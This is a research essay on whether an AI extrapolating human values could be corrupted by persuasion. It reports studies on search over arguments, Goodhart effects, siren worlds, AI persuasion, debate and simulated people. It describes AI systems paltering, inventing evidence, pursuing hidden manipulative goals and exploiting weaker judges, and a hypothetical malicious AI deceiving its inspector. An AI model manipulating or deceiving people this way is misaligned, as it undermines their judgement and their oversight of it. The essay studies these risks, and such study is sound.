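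Presenting the arguments in several orders would at least show how much the order matters. Yudkowsky's suggestion of two different orders of evaluation is a modest start, since ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. An extrapolator could try a thousand of these at random and see how widely the endpoints differ. If nearly all the endpoints agree, the order probably isn't responsible for the result, though the arguments could still be bad ones that persuade in any order.

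The number of possible sequences grows quickly when the extrapolator also chooses which arguments to use. There are more than 60 billion billion ways to pick ten arguments from a hundred and put them in order. A persuader with a fast enough simulation could search through a great many of them.

### The strongest of a thousand arguments

A simple model shows what such a search would find. In the model, an argument's persuasive force is the sum of two scores, correctness and exploit. Exploit is whatever moves the listener regardless of correctness, such as flattery or an appeal to a known bias. The two scores are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. The extrapolator tries 1,000 arguments on copies of the simulated person and keeps the one that moves them most.

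The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning argument's force divides between correctness and exploit in proportion to their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, each supplies half the force. If exploit's standard deviation is three times as large, its variance is nine times as large, and correctness supplies only a tenth of the force. The table gives the winning argument's average scores, in standard deviations of correctness.

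| Spread of exploit | Arguments tried | Correctness of the winner | Exploit of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as correctness | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Same as correctness | 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Three times correctness | 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Three times correctness | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 13.8 |

Even in the third row, the winner is more correct than about 85% of arguments, and a longer search finds an even more correct one. So in this model, selecting arguments for force is better than choosing them at random. The danger is that someone could take all of the winner's force for correctness, and so overestimate how correct it is by a factor of ten.

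A developer can search for persuasive arguments without intending to manipulate anyone. For example, the developer might ask an AI for philosophical arguments, have professional philosophers grade them, and train the AI on the grades. This selects arguments that convince philosophers, for whatever reason.

Extreme exploits are very rare if exploits follow a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop that assumption in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They study AI systems trained on a reward that equals true value plus error, which has the same form as correctness plus exploit.

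They prove two results for when value and error are independent. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are under a bell curve, and value has no upper limit, then demanding a higher and higher reward raises the expected value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common, and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then the expected value eventually falls back to the ordinary average, the same as choosing at random.

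*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay on the same model, explains the difference. Under bell curves, each extra unit of either component is harder to find than the last, so a very high total most likely combines a good amount of both. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an enormous amount of one. If extreme exploits are easier to find than extreme correctness, the score of the winning argument will come almost entirely from exploits.

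A cruder example shows how a longer search can make things worse. Suppose one argument in a thousand exploits a weak spot in the listener, and the rest exploit nothing. Those few are more persuasive than all the others, and they differ so much in strength that correctness hardly affects which of them wins. The winner's average correctness is then about 1.5 in a search of ten arguments, 2.3 in a hundred, 1.2 in a thousand, and close to zero in ten thousand. The best length is in the hundreds at most, but only someone who already knew how common such arguments are could work that out.

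All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the spread of exploit across arguments, and correctness may not be a single quantity, especially for values. The independence assumption is also doubtful. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that an expert's opinion of a proposal is ordinarily a good guide to its quality, but superhumanly clever manipulation would break this connection altogether instead of acting like random noise.

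If errors are not independent of quality, even rare ones can spoil the search. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only middling options have any error. Applied to arguments, this would mean that only mediocre ones could exploit the listener. A search for very forceful arguments would then keep choosing mediocre ones, because exploiting the listener would give them more force than the excellent ones.

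Kwa and colleagues also examined two fairly small reward models, programs that score text in place of human raters, and found mostly light tails. This is mildly encouraging about those programs but provides little evidence about people. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the text that might have produced an extreme score.

### Siren worlds

A search can also cover whole futures. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a malicious AI restricted to designing possible worlds for a human inspector to approve or reject. It must do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details the inspector will never reach.

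The world need not rely on hypnotic colours. In Armstrong's version, it looks wrong and rather frightening at first, with a hint of something worth understanding. The inspector looks further and seems to learn more about what makes a life good. The inspector finds half-formed ideas confirmed and every doubt replaced by a deeper insight, which unfortunately is also what happens in an excellent education.

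Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't require a malicious AI. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so an unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection could find one. It could also find a marketing world, which hides no special horror but whose features are all there to impress. A world where everyone keeps telling a hypothetical observer how happy they are might score higher than a truly good world, where people have no reason to do so.

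An extrapolator might likewise search for the course of reading that leaves the simulated Fred most certain of his values and most grateful for having learned them. His certainty and gratitude would then no longer be much evidence that he had learned anything, because the search would have selected for them.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less thoroughly. One could accept the first world that seems good enough, or consider only the about 33 million worlds that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. Siren worlds should be rare in such a small and ordinary collection, provided that none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that aims to pass the inspection. An extrapolator could do something similar by drawing its arguments at random from those people have made. But it would also miss some excellent arguments, perhaps including those behind the moral growth that Yudkowsky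 hoped to find.

### Sincere, persuasive and wrong

An AI with good intentions could do much the same damage. Suppose it works out an ethical theory that contains a mistake, and explains the theory so well that nearly everyone accepts it. It hides nothing it considers important, but its listeners have no agreed answers to check the theory against.

The AI may have been misled by the same arguments. If its developers trained it on human approval, it may have learned to be convinced by whatever convinces people, including arguments that exploit flaws in their reasoning. In that case, asking whether the AI believes what it says would not protect people from manipulation.

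Breakey makes a related point about human persuaders. Anna can be sincere and still be wrong about abortion, and people tend to overrate their own rationality. By hiding the facts from Bob, she also loses the chance for him to correct her. A very persuasive AI could lose this chance without hiding anything, because it would keep persuading its critics.

Suppose the AI is right about nine moral questions out of ten. If it is only moderately persuasive, many people will still disagree with it on each question, and some of them will be right about the tenth. If it is overwhelmingly persuasive, everyone will be right about nine questions and wrong about one. That may well be better than what people believe now, so the case against such an AI depends on how much the one error matters and whether anyone could still reverse it. CEV would make reversal harder, since people's extrapolated wishes would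 converge on the mistake as firmly as on everything else.

### How persuadable are people?

These worries assume that a good enough persuader could convince people of almost anything. The philosopher McKenna doubts this in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, because people look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, and because propaganda and advertising usually change attitudes only slightly. McKenna suggests that there may be limits to how persuadable people are that no future technology would remove.

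When McKenna was writing, studies had found AI roughly as persuasive as people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than experts, though that is still far from unlimited persuasive power. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, the advantage disappeared against coached elite debaters when the AI had to write at human length and speed.

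If McKenna is right about limits, the search model's result is much more reassuring. Suppose exploit can never add more than 2 points of force. An argument with a force of 5 must then have a correctness of at least 3, so a long search for forceful arguments will find good ones. The ceiling on exploit therefore determines how far an extrapolator can treat persuasive force as evidence of correctness.

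Evidence about living people may understate how far simulated people can be swayed. A canvasser who tries a clumsy trick puts the household on its guard, but an AI extrapolating someone's values can restart the simulation after every failure, and the simulated person won't remember the earlier attempts. Being alert to bad intentions also offers little protection against an AI that has none. However, if nothing would turn Fred into an egoist, restarting the simulation won't change that, no matter how many times the AI tries.

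Small effects can also be enough when a person is close to a decision. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor never makes the judge more than 50% confident of anyone's guilt, yet gets twice as many convictions as he would by revealing the whole truth.

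## Do correct arguments persuade people better than incorrect ones?

Nobody has measured how much of an argument's persuasive force comes from its correctness. But researchers can have the same persuader argue for the truth in some conversations and against it in others, then count how many people change their minds. The test is imperfect because someone can give a bad argument for a true conclusion. Still, if true conclusions have better arguments and people respond to good arguments, the persuader should change more minds when arguing for the truth.

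### Questions with known answers

The simplest version of the test is the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 888 people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful.

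People working alone answered correctly 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The fall was slightly larger than the rise, 15 points against 12, but people also started with more right answers than wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help, and truthful persuasion corrected 12 of them, or two in five. Misleading persuasion turned 15 of the 70 right answers wrong, or about one in five. The effects of human persuaders followed the same pattern but were smaller.

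By this measure, truth had a clear advantage. Part of that advantage may have arisen because people are often less sure of the answers they get wrong, which would make those answers easier to change.

People may not become more accurate even when correct arguments persuade them better than incorrect ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, in some cases after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. The adviser changed people's minds 75% of the time when it was right and they had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when it was wrong and they had started out right. But people had more often started out right, so the adviser corrected 62 wrong answers and reversed 71 right ones, and overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. A simulated person whose values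 are mostly sound could likewise end up with worse ones if the extrapolator supplies a skilled advocate for every alternative.

Liu and colleagues found that the quiz takers became more careful with practice. Their willingness to follow Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow its right advice did not change significantly. When someone stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer despite Claude's attempt to change their mind, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6%. The quiz takers could recognize wrong advice because they already knew some of the answers. Someone listening to arguments about value has fewer chances to check the advice against what they already know.

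### Arguing for and against conspiracies

In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a favourite conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that Costello's team partly credited the AI's familiarity with obscure versions of each theory and with little-known counterarguments. But the AI argued only against the theories, so this result doesn't show whether correct arguments persuade people better than incorrect ones.

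*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments rated 91% of these theories false. In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it argued against the theory, and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced nearly the same result, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

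So on average, arguments for the truth were no more persuasive than arguments against it. In both experiments, participants even rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them.

Two other results favoured correct arguments. Arguments against a conspiracy more often produced very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. Belief also fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, when a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims. But the correction came last, and participants also learned that the first AI had misled them, so it is hard to tell from this result how people would decide if they heard both cases on equal terms.

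In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against conspiracies stayed about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, but the case in favour dropped to 4.6. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the AI did not argue for the conspiracy, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue in favour, it was 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version.

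It did this mostly with true statements. Another AI fact-checked its claims in favour of conspiracies and rated only 5.9% of them as clearly false. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The five favourable reports about the Capulets were misleading in the same way.

If the figures are roughly right, removing most of the false premises from the case for a false conclusion reduced its persuasive effect by only about a third. This is discouraging for an extrapolator that relies on checking premises. However, telling an AI to be accurate is less strict than checking everything it says, and the groups compared were recruited separately.

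The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23.2 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 17.1 when arguing against it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points and lowered it by 25.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the conspiracy or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the researchers had asked it to argue in favour. Whether such conversations move people towards the truth depends a good deal on how a company has trained its AI.

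Costello and colleagues also asked these participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points after the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points after the case in favour, whichever model made it. People seem to be more careful about what they publicly endorse than about what they privately find plausible.

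An extrapolator could make use of fear of embarrassment by asking the simulated person which conclusions they would defend in public. That might filter out some false beliefs about the moon landing. It would work less well for values, because fear of embarrassment also favours whatever the people around them already approve of.

### More claims, accurate or not

Researchers can't score political opinions as right or wrong, but they can check the claims a persuader makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample of those claims its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

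Overall, 81% of the AI models' claims were accurate. Of eight strategies tested, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to supply facts and evidence also made some models less accurate. For the newest version of GPT-4o in the study, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Smaller open models showed a similar tradeoff when researchers used a second model to select the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This made them 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

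Despite these results, the rest of the evidence suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either. The false claims look like a by-product of making many claims. In an average conversation, the AI made 5.6 claims, of which about one was inaccurate. Under the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1, of which between six and seven were inaccurate. The number of accurate claims also more than tripled.

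*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when comparing AI with crowd workers, elite debaters and professional fundraisers across 18,978 conversations. The AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. When it was limited to human speed and message length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

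Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so the link could partly reflect something else about persuaders who make many claims. People in a 14-minute chat also have little opportunity to look anything up. An extrapolator could fix that by giving the simulated person a reliable fact-checker, but it would still have to decide how much to say for each side. If 37 true claims for egoism persuade better than 12 true claims for altruism, the extrapolator can influence which values the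 person ends up with just by covering one side more thoroughly.

### Do manipulative techniques add force?

If arguments persuaded people largely by exploiting them, telling an AI to use manipulative techniques should make it noticeably more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told one version to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt, and told another version with the same goal not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

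In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but they were not significantly different from each other. In the investment conversations, manipulative instructions made the AI better at strengthening people's existing views but no better at reversing them. With health supplements, they made it better at reversing people's preferences.

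This fits poorly with the view that arguments persuade mostly through exploits, at least for the eight familiar techniques the researchers counted. People have had a lifetime of practice with guilt and false urgency. An AI that searched for whatever worked might find less familiar techniques, and the experiment didn't measure how well those would work. It also couldn't measure whether truth had an advantage, because the researchers invented the investments and supplements. The results in India differed from those in the UK and US on nearly every measure, so a good estimate of how exploitable people are in one country might not hold in another.

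### Two AIs and a judge

Most of the persuaders so far have had no opponent. In a debate experiment, two AIs defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser who might argue for either answer, and 60% with no help.

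The researchers also had the AIs draft several arguments and keep the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge, a small version of the search for the strongest of a thousand arguments. When the judges were AIs, making a single adviser more persuasive in this way lowered their accuracy, as the search model suggests it would. But making both debaters more persuasive raised it, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the search than the one with the wrong answer. So selecting arguments for persuasiveness can help judges reach the right answer when an equally able opponent can reply. However, the judges in this experiment had an unusual advantage, because they could trust every quotation the tool marked as genuine.

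Rahman and colleagues also ran debates on their COVID-19 claims, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. People with mainstream views about COVID-19 were much less likely to abandon a correct answer after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study, and it does not use a hidden text. It covers five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were people without expertise in the subject. The table shows the percentage of human judgments that were correct before or without help, and after it.

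| Study | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |

In the last row, judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Debate took them from below that level to slightly above it, while the people with a single adviser started higher and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to a related question that wasn't debated, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, and voting weighted by confidence took them from 45.8% to 65.3%.

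AI judges gained much less. In one comparison, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In panels of different kinds of judges, the pattern reversed. In a process like CEV, where simulated people influence one another, the make-up of the group may therefore determine whether a correct minority keeps its answer.

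Other studies have also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debate did no better than a judge answering alone when the debaters had no private information, and work in which it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. In another study, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes Engels and colleagues' comparison of four methods of supervising AI. Debate did best, but every method worked less often as the AI became stronger relative to its supervisor. An extrapolator far more capable than the people it simulates would be in the range where these methods work least often.

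All these experiments needed known correct answers to score the judges. Nobody has such an answer for what the avenger owes a dead brother, so a debate about that could make judges confident when nobody can check their accuracy.

### How long the changes last

Most of these researchers measured opinions minutes after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their political opinions a second time. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

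An extrapolation process that stopped right after a persuasive conversation would therefore record changes that would mostly fade in the real person within a year. Waiting longer before recording the person's values might avoid this, but it might not remove the effects of bad arguments any more than those of good ones. The follow-up did not compare the two, and people forget sound reasons as well as unsound ones. If the idealization gives the simulated person a better memory, it may also preserve the effects of bad arguments that the real person would have forgotten.

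### Philosophers and runaway trolleys

The experiments closest to reflection about values vary the order in which people see moral examples. In the best-known pair of examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Many people approve of diverting the trolley but condemn pushing the person. One attempt to justify this difference is the doctrine of double effect, a long-standing ethical principle that harm is easier to justify as a side effect of doing good than as a means to it.

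In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including principles they would already have known well.

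The second result is more troubling for an extrapolator. If the order of the cases has already influenced a person's principles, those principles can't serve as an independent check on an unstable judgement about a case.

In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects among philosophers. The effects were no smaller among those who reported expertise on the issues or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either. The study partially replicates their earlier finding, but not independently.

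A short pause during a questionnaire is a poor substitute for the years of thought that an extrapolation process might simulate. But the philosophers already had years of training, and their answers were not noticeably more stable than anyone else's. An extrapolator could also show the simulated person how they answered in each order and ask which answers they stand by, which these experiments did not do. Some people would probably settle on one view, but others might find that their choice depends on which set of answers they read first.

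## Would a simulated person change their mind as the real person would?

An extrapolator could ask a living philosopher which of the two sets of answers to keep. Usually, though, it would have to predict the philosopher's choice, and it might get that wrong.

A mistake like this is different from manipulation. Suppose the egoist novel converts the simulated reader but would have bored the real one. The conversion is then no evidence about the real reader's values, and we can see that without a theory of legitimate influence. Even a perfect copy of you would fall for every trick that works on you, and an inaccurate copy may also fall for tricks that don't.

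### Simulating Fred and predicting Fred

After thirty years, Fred's sister may know him well enough to predict that he would never sell his canoe. She doesn't have to follow his thoughts to do this. A simulation would work through each step as Fred hears the offer, remembers who built the canoe, and refuses. Prediction takes less work, and with enough experience it can be just as accurate. It is less reliable for an argument unlike any that Fred has heard, and a process that covers decades of reflection will contain many such arguments.

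Yudkowsky defines the target as what would happen to the actual mind after the upgrades, and lets the AI approximate it however it can. He thinks even unlimited computing power would not allow a perfect simulation, because random quantum events would make Fred and his copy diverge. The process should therefore produce a range of outcomes. He calls this unpredictability "spread". If there is too much of it, he says, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

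He also expects populations to be easier to predict than individuals. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to something, without knowing how Fred would vote. He thinks very rough models of individuals might be enough for limited help in an emergency.

Very detailed models raise a moral problem because a simulation of Fred might itself be a person. The extrapolator could make that person suffer through a simulated feud and then switch them off. Yudkowsky considers requiring that the simulations not be sentient. He accepts that this may limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals, and he worries that it might also bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. For example, it might prevent the AI from using extrapolation to decide what counts as a sentient simulation, because the AI would need the answer before it could safely simulate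 anyone considering the question.

Some people change their minds because of an argument, and others because they have buried a child or lived through a famine. If an AI can model the first kind of change without creating experiences but not the second, a ban on creating them would also bias the result towards what people can learn from arguments. This would be a problem for Sobel's version of subjectivism, which requires people to know what living with their options would feel like, because a simulation that feels nothing can't find that out. The AI might still predict what Fred would say if he had found out.

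### Yielding too easily and resisting too long

The simulated person can accept an argument that the real person would reject, or reject one that the real person would accept. Even if the simulation makes both errors equally often, a search for arguments that persuade the simulated person tends to find cases of the first error.

Suppose an extrapolator has 1,000 arguments, 20 of which would change the real Fred's mind. Its simulation of Fred matches his response to 95% of the arguments that would change his mind and 95% of those that wouldn't. The simulated Fred is then swayed by 19 of the 20 arguments that would work on the real Fred, and by 49 of the 980 that wouldn't. So nearly three quarters of the arguments that sway the simulation (49 of 68) would not have changed the real Fred's mind. The search also discards the one argument that the simulation wrongly resists, and no one notices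 the omission.

Choosing the most forceful of the 68 arguments may make things worse, because arguments whose force the simulation exaggerates are more likely to be chosen, just as exploits were in the search model. An extrapolator that looked instead for values no argument could shift would have the opposite problem, because it would favour values that the simulated Fred keeps because of errors in the simulation.

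### Language models in place of people

Researchers already use language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind chatbots, as stand-ins for people in experiments. These models are crude compared with the extrapolator Yudkowsky imagined, but researchers can check their responses against those of the people they replace.

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite replies, and mark any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time.

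They were wrong in different directions. The table shows two of the models, with percentages worked out from the reported error rates.

| Model and task | Yielded to replies that had failed | Resisted replies that had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 75% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicting the poster | 17% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 27% | 62% |

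In the middle row, the model predicted, as an outside observer, whether the reply would persuade the poster. All eight models became more resistant to persuasion under these instructions. So a developer could turn an overly persuadable simulation of Fred into an overly stubborn one by changing the instructions, without learning anything new about Fred.

The models also agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people. This weakens the safeguard of testing each winning argument on a second simulation built from a different model, because the second simulation will often make the same mistake.

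The test was hard because the models were given only what the posters had written, and a human stranger might not have done much better. Some posters may also have changed their minds without marking the reply that persuaded them. The models did no worse on posts about values than on posts about facts, which is mildly encouraging.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one persuader only repeated that the disputed claim was true, or that it was false. Two kinds of simulated listener, both language models with written instructions, moved further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by about 8 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. In one conversation about internet censorship, a listener's agreement with the persuader rose from 3% to 92% after repetition but hardly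 changed after GPT-5's arguments.

The researchers then ranked the repeater against five leading AI models. It came second with one kind of listener and first with another, so a developer who used the listener that ranked it first to find the best persuader would have chosen a program that offers no arguments. The repeater came last with a third kind of listener, which keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it by a fixed rule. An AI judge rated this third listener about as humanlike as real participants. But in a small test, the listener predicted real people's beliefs only slightly better than the other two did, so its resistance to repetition doesn't show that it would respond correctly to a subtle argument.

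Simulated shoppers seem to have a related weakness. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real purchase records and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who did not buy. An extrapolator with this fault would be least accurate about people who would have said no.

### Knowing the person better

The natural remedy is to give the model more information about the person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 391 people in the UK with a simulated counterpart. The participants gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and gave their opinions again. Six models received the same comments, along with each person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details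 and personality scores.

On average, the final opinions of five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction. For individuals, the typical error was between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a five-point scale. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that populations are easier to predict than individuals. However, the models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and they favoured the neutral answer. When the models had to guess the starting opinions as well, all six failed to reproduce the final ones. Leaving out the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

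Pohl and colleagues also asked the human participants and the models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. The correlation between each model's rankings and those of its human counterparts was close to zero. This is a serious problem for an extrapolator, because it could predict a person's final opinion roughly correctly without identifying which argument moved them. There would then be no reliable basis for deciding whether the change was legitimate.

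People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to prefer the same comments regardless of whom it was simulating. A population simulated this way would agree more than real people do. An AI carrying out CEV could then mistake this uniformity for agreement among humans.

A model predicts a person's answers better from an interview and surveys than from demographic details alone. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to other survey questions. With only demographic details, it matched 60.4% of the answers, barely better than always choosing the most popular one. With the interview and surveys, it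 matched 72.8%. That is not far below the best anyone could expect, since people repeated only 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

Adding the interviews and surveys also addressed a criticism by Peng and colleagues, who had found that simulated individuals resembled a generic person more than the real individual. Park and colleagues found the same when the model had only demographic details, but when it also had the interviews and surveys, the simulations resembled the real individual more than a generic person.

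But predicting what people think is easier than predicting how they will react. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both the people and their simulations. Even when the simulations used the interviews and surveys, their effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. Part of this gap may come from simulated people varying too little, because the researchers measured each effect relative to the variation between people. The simulations were much better at identifying which experiments had large effects and which had small ones.

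Other work also suggests that simulations reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which used ratings of political headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results while others exaggerated or distorted their size. There is also some contrary evidence. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found that the responses of participants and their simulated twins changed at similar rates.

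A researcher who wants to know whether a leaflet works at all may only need to predict which way it shifts people's views. An AI extrapolating someone's values must also predict how far an argument would shift them, because an argument that would make the avenger hesitate is very different from one that would end the feud.

### When the simulator's own views move

A long extrapolation also gives the model a lot to read, and reading can change its answers even when it isn't simulating anyone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked AI assistants for their positions before and after giving them a task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions after reading long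 texts, although nobody was trying to persuade it.

Geng and colleagues also measured what the assistants did, for example by having them choose between tools that implied different positions. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40% of cases, much more often than its stated positions did. An extrapolator could therefore record a different endpoint depending on whether it asked the simulated person what they valued or observed what they did.

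None of these assistants was simulating a particular person, so the results don't show how far a simulated Fred would drift. They do show that an extrapolator built on such a model would have to separate Fred's moral growth from changes in the model. One control would be to give the simulated Fred an irrelevant text of the same length and see whether his answer changed. This would detect a general effect of length, but it wouldn't detect whether a text had changed the model's answer when it would not have changed Fred's.

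Pohl and colleagues' models did reasonably well only when they started from a person's real opinion. In a longer simulation, each round after the first starts instead from the opinion that the previous round produced. The researchers warn that errors may then compound, which they call simulation drift.

### Nobody to compare with

Researchers can test a simulated reaction to three comments by showing the same comments to the real person. They could follow people through a philosophy degree and compare them with simulated students. But nobody can test the endpoint of a thousand years of reflection this way, because no real person has reflected for that long.

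Good short-term results are weak evidence about where a long simulation will end up. Suppose a simulation pushes people towards egoism by a tenth of a point a year on a 100-point scale. No ordinary experiment would detect this, but over a thousand years it could move someone from one end of the scale to the other.

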